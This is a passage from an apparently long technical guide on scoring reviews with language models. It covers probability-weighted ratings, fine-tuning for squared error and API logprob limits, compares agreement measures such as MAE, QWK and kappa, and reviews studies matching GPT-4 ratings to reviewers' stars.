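The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five worked examples, and for DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human comparisons. The first number in each cell is the Spearman correlation with the human scores, and the second is RMSE after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1.

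| Texts | Qwen, mean score | Qwen, pairs | DeBERTa, 1,000 pairs | DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fear | 0.87; 0.20 | 0.84; 0.16 | 0.83; 0.23 | 0.89; 0.19 |
| Negative advertising | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.87; 0.19 | 0.88; 0.20 | 0.89; 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66; 0.29 | 0.56; 0.19 | 0.70; 0.21 | 0.73; 0.22 |

Comparing pairs worked better than taking the model's most likely score, but Licht and colleagues conclude that the weighted mean works better still. The weighted mean ranked the texts better in all three collections, but comparing pairs gave smaller errors in two of them. Those smaller errors may be partly due to the test itself, because the human scores and the pairwise scores both came from a Bradley-Terry model.

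Comparisons also require many more requests. A thousand reviews form 499,500 possible pairs. Even if each review appeared in only 20 comparisons, there would be 10,000 pairs. Licht and colleagues gave the model each pair four times to cancel out effects of order and labelling, which would bring the total to 40,000 requests, compared with 1,000 for rating each review directly. Comparisons also give only a relative position for each review, so someone would still need reviews with known ratings to convert the positions into stars. For star ratings, the weighted mean is more practical.

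Some of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the human scores. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen and the human scores had ranked in clearly opposite orders, and had four people judge them again without knowing which ranking was the model's. By majority vote, the four sided with the model 41 times and with the original human scores once. Two of them had co-written the study, and the sample contained only extreme disagreements. The test also measured how readers judge a text, so it does not show that a model can correct the stars a reviewer gave.

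### Why confident models gain little

Averaging can help only if the model spreads its probability over several ratings. If it gives 97% to four stars and 3% to five, the mean is 4.03, hardly different from the mode. Llama-3.3-70B put so much of its probability on one rating that its scores remained clustered around almost the same few values after averaging. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B's scores were also clustered, but its probability was more spread out, so averaging smoothed them more.

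When a model is confident in one rating, averaging over its probabilities gains little if that rating is right and preserves the error if the model is overconfident. The probabilities alone cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing them with a set of human ratings can reveal overconfidence and help correct it.

Rank correlation doesn't measure how close a model's ratings are to the human ones. On the advertisements, without worked examples, the weighted means of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had almost the same Spearman correlation with the human scores (0.89 and 0.91). But Llama's RMSE was 0.29, more than twice Qwen's 0.13.

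For example, suppose the model's average is 4.03 for a five-star review and 4.00 for a four-star review. The order is correct, so the pair counts in full towards the correlation, although the first rating is almost a star too low. The small probabilities the model gives to ratings other than its top choice can therefore improve the order of thousands of reviews while barely changing the error. This probably explains why the large PaLM-2 model improved in order but not in accuracy.

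A user who only wants to find the most negative reviews can mostly ignore this, but anyone who reports average stars or the difference between two products also needs to check how large the errors are.

### Training a model to score

Users with many rated texts can train a model for the task instead of relying on its existing probabilities. Standard fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct digit a high probability, but it ignores how far off the other digits are. For a one-star review, it penalizes probability on "5" no more than probability on "2". Lukasik, Meng and colleagues instead trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its weighted mean and the reviewer's star rating.

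They trained on 10,000 rated Amazon reviews in each product category and tested on 1,500 others. The table gives RMSE in stars for Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Category and model | Untrained, likeliest | Untrained, mean | Standard training, likeliest | Standard training, mean | Squared-error training, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, 2B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
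| Wireless, 9B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Personal care, 2B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Personal care, 9B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Music, 2B | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Music, 9B | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Training on squared error reduced the error by about half or more in every row. The researchers also trained a small extra component that outputs a number directly, without digit probabilities, and its errors were nearly as low, between 0.46 and 0.52. So the training goal seems to matter more than how the score is read out. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) got better results from a more elaborate component of this kind than from squared-error training of the whole model, but they tested it on sentence similarity, translation and code, not reviews.

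These gains require rated reviews from the same source, and the model presumably learns, in part, how those buyers use the stars. An organisation with unrated survey comments would have to collect ratings first. The study by Licht and colleagues suggests that it might need fewer than 10,000. With 2,000 human comparisons, DeBERTa ordered two of the three collections better than Qwen did, and 1,000 were enough for grandstanding. Although they trained DeBERTa on pairs, it scores each new text on its own, so using it requires no further pairwise comparisons.

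### When the interface hides the probabilities

These methods are easiest to use with an open model on one's own computer, because commercial services often restrict access to the probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from 2026 stating that reasoning models do not support them. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting probabilities with reasoning turned off, but an empty list when they also required the answer in a fixed data format. These restrictions change often, so it is worth sending a test request before planning a project that depends on the probabilities.

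Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o, at least one of the nine possible scores was missing from the top 20 tokens for more than 90% of texts. These gaps matter little, because a missing score usually has a tiny probability. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes giving missing scores a probability of 0.00001 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and other small values gave practically the same results.

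Two technical mistakes can do more damage. The first is reading the wrong digit as the rating. If the model writes an explanation first, the text may contain other digits, as in "2 of the 5 features work", and a program has to find the one that is the rating. A fixed label such as "Score:" before the rating makes this easier. The second is misreading the probability of "1" on a scale from 0 to 10. Some models split "10" into two tokens, so the probability of "1" as the first token covers both 1 and 10. Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9 to avoid this.

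If the service returns no probabilities, the user can ask for the same rating several times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and average the answers. The share of answers at each rating estimates that rating's probability. The typical error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. In the keyboard example, where the probabilities are unusually spread out, an average of eight answers would typically be off by about 0.6 stars from the model's true mean. If single answers typically differed from that mean by half a star, the average of eight would typically be off by less than 0.2 stars.

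Averaging eight answers may be a reasonable default. In tests by Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, the large PaLM-2 model scored the similarity of sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. Its RMSE was 0.628 with ordinary decoding, 0.603 with the average of eight answers and 0.598 with the average of 16. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also uses eight answers and requests them all in a single call.

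The computation needed to collect several ratings depends mainly on how much the model writes. A computer can process the review once and reuse that work for every answer, so generating eight single-digit ratings instead of one adds little. Hidden reasoning adds much more, because the model generates it again for each rating. Qwen3.7-Plus used about 512 tokens per answer in the prompt tests described earlier. At that rate, rating each of 10,000 reviews eight times would take about 41 million tokens, compared with about 5 million for rating each one once.

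Sampling repeated answers also often misses the small probabilities that break ties. A rating with a probability of 3% has only a 22% chance of appearing among eight answers. With a very confident model, the user may pay for eight identical answers and learn no more than from one, so it is worth trying this on a few dozen reviews first.

Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they extracted the score, as well as which model and scale they used. Their way of combining scores from small open models reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 using the models' written scores, 0.310 using scores based on probabilities, and 0.367 using both.

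## Measuring agreement on an ordered scale

The same set of model ratings can score very well on one measure of agreement and very poorly on another. Suppose that of 100 reviews, 60 have five stars, 20 have four, 8 have three, 4 have two and 8 have one, which is close to the Amazon distribution shown earlier. A constant rater gives every review five stars regardless of the text. A harsh rater understands every review but rates it one star too low, except for one-star reviews, because the scale goes no lower.

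| Reviewer's stars | Number of reviews | Constant rater | Harsh rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

In the formulas below, h is the reviewer's rating of a review, m is the model's rating of it, n is the number of reviews, and Σ means a sum over all reviews.

### Counting matches

Exact match = (number of reviews with m = h) / n

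Within-one agreement = (number of reviews with |m − h| ≤ 1) / n

Exact match, also called accuracy, does not depend on the size of a mistake. It is 60% for the constant rater and only 8% for the harsh rater.

Within-one agreement counts neighbouring ratings as matches, so the constant rater gets 80% and the harsh rater gets 100%. This is a very easy test on a five-point scale. A rater that always answered "four" would get 88%, missing only the ones and twos. With three categories, always choosing the middle one gives 100%. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) compared measures on collections of tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative. In most of these collections, within-one agreement was a poor guide to which systems were better on several other measures at once.

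Exact match needs to be compared with a baseline, such as a rater that always gives the most common rating. That rater's accuracy equals the most common rating's share of the data, as Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2019) point out in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, a description of a public competition in rating tweets. On the 100 reviews, the constant rater would get 60%, so a model with 65% exact match would be only five points better. On a benchmark with equal numbers of reviews at each star level, the constant rater would get 20%, and 65% would be a large improvement.

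### Measuring distance

MAE = Σ |m − h| / n

Mean signed error = Σ (m − h) / n

The constant rater's MAE is (20 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 8 × 4) / 100 = 0.80 stars. The harsh rater's is 0.92, so the constant rater does better on this measure despite ignoring the text. Always answering "five" would also give an MAE of about 0.8 on the Amazon and Trustpilot reviews described earlier. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that a model can have a low MAE and still fail to distinguish good work from poor.

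Mean signed error shows whether ratings run too high or too low. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it alongside MAE for language models that grade text. The mean signed error is +0.80 for the constant rater and −0.92 for the harsh one. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that rated half the reviews two stars too high and the other half two stars too low would have a mean signed error of zero.

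Both averages mostly reflect the five-star reviews, because there are so many of them. One remedy is to compute the MAE separately for each star level and then average the five results:

Class-averaged MAE = (MAE on 1-star reviews + … + MAE on 5-star reviews) / 5

This gives (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 2.0 for the constant rater and (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8 for the harsh one, which reverses their order. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) describes a later round of the tweet competition that used this measure because the ratings were unevenly distributed. In the 2016 test set, 10,081 of 20,632 tweets were neutral and only 138 were highly negative. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026) also uses the measure because low-level monsters far outnumber high-level ones.

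However, a few reviews can have a large influence on class-averaged MAE. Each two-star review in the example counts 15 times as much as each five-star review, and an error of three stars on one two-star review adds 0.15 to the result. The measure also favours middle ratings. A rater that always answered "three" would have a class-averaged MAE of 1.2, compared with 2.0 for one that always answered "five", even though the plain MAE would be 1.60 for "three" and only 0.80 for "five". The baseline for class-averaged MAE should therefore be a constant three.

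### Comparing whole distributions

Some users need only the share of reviews at each star level. Earth mover's distance (EMD) compares two rating distributions as if they were piles of earth along the scale. It is the smallest amount of moving, in shares of reviews times stars, that turns one distribution into the other. If F(k) is the share of reviews to which people gave k stars or fewer, and G(k) is the same share for the model, then:

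EMD = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

The EMD is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.92 for the harsh rater and 0.80 for the constant rater. Both equal the MAE because each rater's mistakes all go in one direction. When mistakes go both ways, EMD is usually smaller than MAE, and it can be zero even if the individual ratings are useless. For example, a shuffling rater that assigns exactly 60 fives, 20 fours, 8 threes, 4 twos and 8 ones in random order has an EMD of zero, but its MAE averages 1.16.

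Nakov and colleagues made estimating the distribution a separate part of their competition. They note that a system good at rating single texts is not necessarily good at estimating the share of texts at each rating, or vice versa.

### Correlation

Pearson correlation = (covariance of h and m) / (standard deviation of h × standard deviation of m)

Covariance is positive when high ratings from the model tend to go with high ratings from reviewers. Spearman correlation applies the Pearson correlation formula to ranks instead of stars, and tied reviews share their average rank.

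The harsh rater has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 0.999. The Spearman correlation is just short of 1 because this rater gives one star to both one-star and two-star reviews. The constant rater's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero.

Ratings can correlate highly with human ones and still be too high or too low. Amigó and colleagues give the example of three items whose true ratings are 3, 4 and 5. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 have the same correlation with the true ratings as predictions of 2, 3 and 4, although every rating in the second set is closer to the truth.

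### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both give many fives will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected from luck alone:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the exact match, and p_e is the sum of five products, each the reviewers' share of one rating times the model's share of it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

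For the constant rater, p_o and p_e are both 0.60, so kappa is 0. For the harsh rater, p_o is 0.08 and p_e is 0.149, so kappa is −0.08. A kappa of 0 is right for the constant rater, but the harsh rater gets no credit either, because kappa still weights every mistake equally.

The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an exact-match rate of 84.9%. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

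Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) combines the correction for chance with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance:

QWK = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between the model's rating m and the human rating h of the same review, Σ (m − h)² / n, where n is the number of reviews. D_e is the average squared difference when every human rating is paired with every model rating, regardless of which review they belong to. Squaring makes a one-star difference count 1, a two-star difference 4 and a four-star difference 16.

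de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give a second form of the formula that makes QWK easier to interpret. If each variance and the covariance are averages over the n reviews, it is:

QWK = 2 × covariance / [variance of h + variance of m + (mean of h − mean of m)²]

When the model and the reviewers have the same mean and the same variance, QWK equals the Pearson correlation. Any difference in either makes QWK smaller. For the harsh rater, the formula gives 2 × 1.264 / (1.520 + 1.082 + 0.846) = 0.73. For the constant rater, the covariance is zero, so QWK is zero. The formula also works with fractional ratings such as 4.35, whereas exact match and unweighted kappa require rounding first.

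The results for all three raters are below, with averages over many shuffles for the shuffling rater.

| Measure | Constant | Harsh | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60% | 8% | 41% |
| Within one | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| MAE | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Mean signed error | +0.80 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Class-averaged MAE | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 0.99 | 0 |
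| Spearman correlation | undefined | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

### Two kappas for the same ratings

In *CARD*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score generated texts from 1 to 5 on how well they suited a particular user's style and interests. They compared its scores with human scores on three kinds of text.

| Text | Unweighted kappa | QWK | Pearson |
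|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.382 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Titles of research papers | 0.415 | 0.652 | 0.725 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.354 | 0.588 | 0.655 |
| Average | 0.384 | 0.618 | 0.687 |

Song and colleagues describe the QWK as strong agreement and explain that unweighted kappa is lower because it penalises even one-point differences heavily. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't make the higher figure the correct one. The model often missed the exact score, as the kappa of 0.38 shows, though the QWK of 0.62 suggests that most of the misses were small.

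QWK is about 10% lower than the Pearson correlation on all three kinds of text, so the model's scores must have differed from the human ones in mean, variance or both. If the variances were equal, the means would have to be almost half a standard deviation apart. None of the measures in the table show whether the model was too generous or too strict, but a mean signed error would have.

Quadratic weights usually produce the highest figure. The harsh rater, for example, has an unweighted kappa of −0.08, a linear one of 0.38 and a quadratic one of 0.73. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison of 20 published tables, in 19 of which quadratic weights gave a higher value than linear weights, which penalise a two-star mistake only twice as much as a one-star mistake. The paper also warns that researchers may choose lenient weights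 to make their agreement look better.

### What QWK assumes

QWK treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) acknowledges the objection that human rating scales may not have equal steps, then sets it aside. This assumption can change the result considerably. If the step from four to five stars were twice as large as the others, the harsh rater's QWK would fall from 0.73 to 0.55. If it were half as large, QWK would rise to 0.82. MAE, EMD and Pearson correlation also assume equal steps, but Spearman correlation doesn't.

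Amigó and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't assume fixed distances between adjacent ratings. It treats two ratings as close when few items in the human data lie between them, so the distance from four to five stars is large on a site where most reviews have five. Correct answers on rare ratings also raise the score more. By their formula, the constant rater scores 0.51 and the harsh rater 0.56, where 1 is perfect. These similar scores are defensible because both raters are seriously wrong, but a single number can't show that they are wrong in different ways.

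QWK also depends on which reviews are in the sample. If the example contained only the 80 reviews with four or five stars, the harsh rater would still be one star too low on each, but its QWK would drop from 0.73 to 0.27. Because these ratings vary so little, the disagreement expected by chance falls from 3.45 to 1.38, and each one-star error lowers the score more. On a balanced set of reviews, the same rater would get 0.80. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes this sensitivity in general terms, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies.

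*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, provides an extreme case. For ratings of the form of a summary, exact match was 78.6% and no two ratings differed by more than one point, yet QWK was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were the same. The figures would fit a set of 28 items where both raters gave the usual rating to 22 and only one rater departed from it on each of the other six. Such a QWK shows that the sample had too little variety to test whether the raters could tell good from bad, so it is not evidence of poor rating.

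If both raters give every item the same rating, such as four stars, they agree perfectly, but the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0, so a reader who sees only the 0 could mistake perfect agreement for none.

Balanced benchmarks have a different problem, which is that QWK may not depend on how often the raters agree on the middle rating. Warrens (2012) proves in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* that this happens when the scale has an odd number of points and one rater uses each rating as often as its opposite (on a five-point scale, 1 as often as 5 and 2 as often as 4). In one example, three tables with exact matches of 45%, 68% and 84% all have a QWK of 0.50. Linearly weighted kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.48 and 0.54, and Warrens recommends it for anyone who wants a single figure.

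A benchmark with equal numbers of reviews at each star level meets this condition. Correctly rating three-star reviews can therefore add nothing to a model's QWK, although these reviews may well be the hardest to rate.

The choice of measure may often matter little. De Raadt and colleagues found that, in both simulated and real data, QWK and four correlation coefficients usually led to the same conclusion about how reliable the raters were. QWK and the Pearson correlation generally differed little when the two raters had similar means and variances. Trained human raters who share a set of instructions may well meet that condition, but we can't safely assume that a language model will if it has never seen how these reviewers use their stars.

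### Why "substantial" settles little

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical studies, notes that Landis and Koch described the boundaries as arbitrary benchmarks for the example in their paper.

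The verbal label given to a kappa value can depend on how disagreements are weighted. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven methods of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one point apart on two. The unweighted kappa was 0.53, or "moderate", and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.74, or "substantial". Agreement on one more item would have raised the weighted figure to 0.87, or "almost perfect". The paper sensibly reports the raw counts as well.

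Very different ratings can also receive the same label. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) had experts rate the quality of machine-written peer reviews on a five-point scale, and 90 of the reviews received two ratings. The QWK was 0.73, with 96.7% of the pairs within one point, which the paper calls "substantial" agreement. The harsh rater in the example has the same QWK and is within one star even more often, but gives the wrong number of stars to 92 reviews out of 100.

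Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. A QWK of 0.73 means that the average squared disagreement is 27% of what would be expected by chance. Unlike the label "substantial", this description makes clear that the result depends on the level of chance disagreement in that sample.

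### The figures to report

The most useful thing to publish is a five-by-five table of counts, with the reviewers' stars in the rows and the model's in the columns. Readers can compute every measure in this section from it, provided that the model's ratings are whole stars. If there is no room for the table, the smallest adequate set is:

- the number of reviews, and the share at each star level according to the reviewers and according to the model
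- the model's MAE at each star level
- exact match
- QWK, with a confidence interval

Readers can use the two distributions to compute the mean signed error, the EMD and the results of any constant rater, and can then check whether the model beats a constant rater. The five separate MAEs give both the plain and the class-averaged MAE, and they show whether a model does well on five-star reviews but badly on the rest. QWK detects a rater whose distribution is right but whose individual ratings are random. Anyone who plans to sort reviews should add the Spearman correlation, and anyone who uses fractional ratings should state whether they rounded them before computing exact match.

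## How closely model ratings match the stars reviewers gave

In two large tests on English reviews, GPT-4 matched the reviewer's star rating exactly for 63% and 75% of reviews, and came within one star for about 95% in both. These figures are less impressive because most of the reviews had five stars, so a rater could match most of them by giving every review five stars.

The 63% comes from Winter and colleagues. They searched a large shopping site for 12 kinds of product, such as printers and mascara, and collected 28,900 reviews of the products on the first page of results. They gave GPT-4 one review at a time, without any examples.

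The 75% comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Review Classification and Rating Estimation* (Wang, Erqsous and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 200,000 Google Play reviews of 73 mental health apps. The prompt described the model as an expert rater of such apps, and the model had to answer with a single number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). This prompt contained no examples either.

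A smaller study, *Leveraging LLMs for User Rating Prediction from Textual Reviews* (Nnanna, Amujo and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Its prompt described the scale as running from "very negative" to "very positive" and included 50 rated examples, spread evenly across the star levels.

| Reviews and model | Exact match | Within one star | MAE | Constant rater, exact match | Constant rater, MAE |
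|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 63% | about 95% | 0.42 to 0.52 | about 63% | about 0.6 |
| Apps, GPT-4 | 75% | 96% | 0.31 | 60% | 1.06 |
| Hotels, GPT-4o | not reported | not reported | 0.45 | 45% | 0.92 |

The constant rater gives every review the same rating, whichever does best on the measure. That rating is five stars in every case except MAE on hotels, where it is four.

Some of these figures are calculated from numbers in the papers rather than reported there. Those for the apps come from the full table of counts that Wang, Erqsous and colleagues published. For the products, GPT-4 was off by one star on about 32% of reviews and by two to four stars on about 5%, so its mean absolute error (MAE) must be between about 0.42, if all the larger errors were two stars, and 0.52, if they were all four.

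### Most of the exact matches are five-star reviews

Winter and colleagues do not report how many product reviews had each star rating, but their regression results allow a rough estimate. They give an unstandardised and a standardised coefficient for each star level, and the ratio between the two depends on how common that level is. The ratios fit a collection with roughly 63% five-star reviews, 23% four-star, 9% three-star, and 2% or 3% each of two-star and one-star reviews.

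A rater that always answered "five" would therefore match about as many of these reviews as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was still the better rater because it missed by two or more stars on about 5% of reviews, compared with roughly 14% for the constant rater, and its ratings correlated at 0.763 with the reviewers' own.

GPT-4 has a clearer lead on the app reviews, partly because 17% of them had one star, and a constant five is badly wrong on those. The counts also show how its accuracy varied by star level:

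| Reviewer's stars | Share of reviews | Exact match | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 12% | 39% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6% | 41% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 4% | 60% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 17% | 72% | 0.35 |

If there were equal numbers of reviews at each star level, GPT-4 would match the reviewer's rating exactly 60% of the time instead of 75%. Its mean absolute error, averaged across star levels, is 0.47, far better than the 1.2 it would get by always answering "three". Its quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more heavily, is 0.90, while its unweighted kappa, which treats all errors equally, is 0.59, so most of its mistakes were small.

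Wang, Erqsous and colleagues mainly report F1 scores. For three-star reviews, for example, precision is the share of the model's three-star ratings that are correct, and recall is the share of three-star reviews that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The overall score is an average of the F1 scores for each star level, weighted by the number of reviews at that level. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.75. Smaller or older models did worse, with 0.71 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B. Always answering "five" would score 0.45. If each star level counted equally, GPT-4's score would drop from 0.76 to 0.57, because its F1 was 0.90 on five-star reviews but only 0.34 on three-star ones.

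Many of these mistakes don't show up in averages. Across all the app reviews, GPT-4's mean rating was 3.88 and the users' was 3.94. When Wang, Erqsous and colleagues ranked the 73 apps by average rating, eight of the users' top ten were also in GPT-4's top ten. The other two were 14th and 20th in GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4's ratings seem more dependable for comparing apps with hundreds or thousands of reviews than for judging any one review.

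The two studies differ on which reviews are hardest to rate. Among the product reviews, GPT-4's average error was largest for one-star reviews and 0.34 stars smaller than that for five-star reviews, after allowing for length, age and type of product. The error for four-star reviews was almost as large as for one-star reviews. Among the app reviews, errors were largest for three-star and four-star reviews. The result for one-star product reviews is less certain because it is probably based on only about 700 reviews.

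Winter and colleagues also found that GPT-4's average error was 0.058 stars larger for utilitarian goods, such as printers and vacuum cleaners, than for goods people buy for pleasure, such as mascara and smartphones. They had expected the reverse, because reviews of goods bought for pleasure are more emotional. Those reviews used more openly subjective language, which may make the verdict easier to detect. With 28,900 reviews, the difference in error is statistically clear, but it is too small to matter to most users.

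They also state that longer reviews led to larger errors, but the coefficient in their results is negative, which would mean that errors were slightly smaller for longer reviews.

### How well people guess the stars

An exact match of 63% or 75% might be close to what a careful human reader could achieve. The experiment described earlier, in which 1,063 people guessed the stars of 400 product reviews, gives a rough idea of human accuracy. Participants also saw the type of product. Winter and colleagues excluded another 37 people who failed an attention check or took far too long.

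Their article does not give the readers' average error, but it can be estimated from the regression. On reviews that GPT-4 had rated correctly, readers were off by roughly half a star on average. Their error grew by 0.39 stars for each star GPT-4 was off. People and the model evidently had trouble with many of the same reviews. The even mix of star levels also made these reviews harder to rate than a typical sample from the site.

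Nnanna and colleagues found that human readers' ratings matched the reviewers' stars much less closely. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, to rate the 1,000 hotel reviews. The QWK and mean signed error below were calculated from the means, standard deviations and squared errors in their paper.

| Rater | Spearman correlation | QWK | MAE | Mean signed error |
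|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.98 | −0.60 |
| Paid workers | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.09 | −0.36 |
| Always four | undefined | 0 | 0.92 | +0.01 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the reviews nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it gave three stars to 545 of them, when only 110 reviewers had. As a result, its mean absolute error was worse than if it had given every review four stars. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.805 for GPT-4o, which matches the Pearson correlation implied by the paper's other figures.

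The workers also did worse than the constant rater. Shuffling their ratings at random among the reviews would have given an MAE of about 1.22, not much higher than the actual 1.09. Nnanna and colleagues attribute the low correlation of 0.15 to subjectivity, bias and differences in how people understood the context. These are real problems, but they seem unlikely to explain so low a correlation, given that the readers of the product reviews came much closer to the reviewers' stars.

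Careless work is a more likely explanation. One worker rated each review, for four cents, and the task had no attention checks and no restriction on where workers lived. Workers needed an approval rate above 95% on at least 50 earlier tasks, but that doesn't show they read these reviews. If careful workers would have reached a correlation of 0.75 and the rest picked ratings at random with the same overall distribution, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that only about one rating in five came from a careful worker.

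The texts were also unusually hard to read. The examples in the paper are missing most of the short grammatical words and much of the punctuation, as in "staff routinely indifferent point rude". GPT-4o evidently handled this, but a person paid four cents might not try very hard. GPT-4o also had 50 rated examples, while the workers had the site's default template. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o did better than cheap, unchecked annotation, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o reads reviews better than people do.

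Wang, Erqsous and colleagues took 1,728 app reviews on which GPT-4 and the user gave different ratings, and asked workers from the same site which rating was more appropriate. They attributed the ratings to two unnamed raters. The workers chose GPT-4's rating for 61% of the reviews, the user's for 34% and neither for 5%. They had to be in the United States and earned ten cents per review.

That result suggests that many of GPT-4's incorrect ratings would seem reasonable to other readers. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 was right about the stars in those cases, because the workers were judging which number suited the text.

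### Trained classifiers

Classifiers trained on many rated reviews from the same source still tend to match the stars more often than prompted models do. Wang, Erqsous and colleagues trained several classifiers on 80% of the app reviews and tested them on the rest. The best was RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, which matched the stars exactly 80% of the time and had an F1 of 0.79. GPT-4, which had no rated app reviews to learn from, matched them exactly 75% of the time and had an F1 of 0.76.

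The gap is larger on an older benchmark. In 2023, Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested models on 500 reviews from the five-class Yelp benchmark for *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) matched the reviewers' stars on 52.4% of the reviews. A T5 model with 770 million parameters that they had trained on 585,000 Yelp reviews matched 65.6%, and the constant rater matched 18.6%. With only 500 reviews, each model's figure could be off by about four percentage points.

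ChatGPT had trouble with fine distinctions, but when it only had to separate positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, it was right 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than T5 at 96.3%. T5's advantage on the five-star task also depended on having a lot of training data. When trained on ten rated reviews per star level, it reached only 50.6% on that task.

Not every trained classifier is this accurate. In the study by Winter and colleagues, the four that GPT-4 equalled or beat were simpler. Three used word frequencies, the fourth used embeddings, and none was a language model fine-tuned on the reviews. The app and Yelp results suggest that a fine-tuned language model might have beaten GPT-4. But fine-tuned models don't always do better. Nnanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study of hotel reviews in which GPT-4o was 67% accurate and BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, was 60.6% accurate.

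The way researchers prepare the data can also inflate a trained classifier's score. Wang, Erqsous and colleagues made two versions of the app data, each with equal numbers of reviews at every star level. They made the smaller version, with 44,490 reviews, by discarding reviews from the common levels. On that version, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.59 and a large BERT classifier had 0.57. They made the larger version, with 200,000 reviews, by drawing 40,000 from each level and allowing repeats. GPT-4's F1 stayed at 0.59, while BERT's rose to 0.77.

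The researchers credit BERT's gain to the larger number of training examples. But only 8,898 reviews had two stars, so each appeared about 4.5 times on average among the 40,000 two-star examples. If the researchers copied reviews before splitting the data into training and test sets, about 97% of the two-star reviews in the test set would also have been in the training set, and BERT could have recognised them. Its F1 on two-star reviews rose from 0.52 to 0.81, which fits this explanation. The 0.57 from the smaller version is probably a fairer figure.

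### Newer models and other languages

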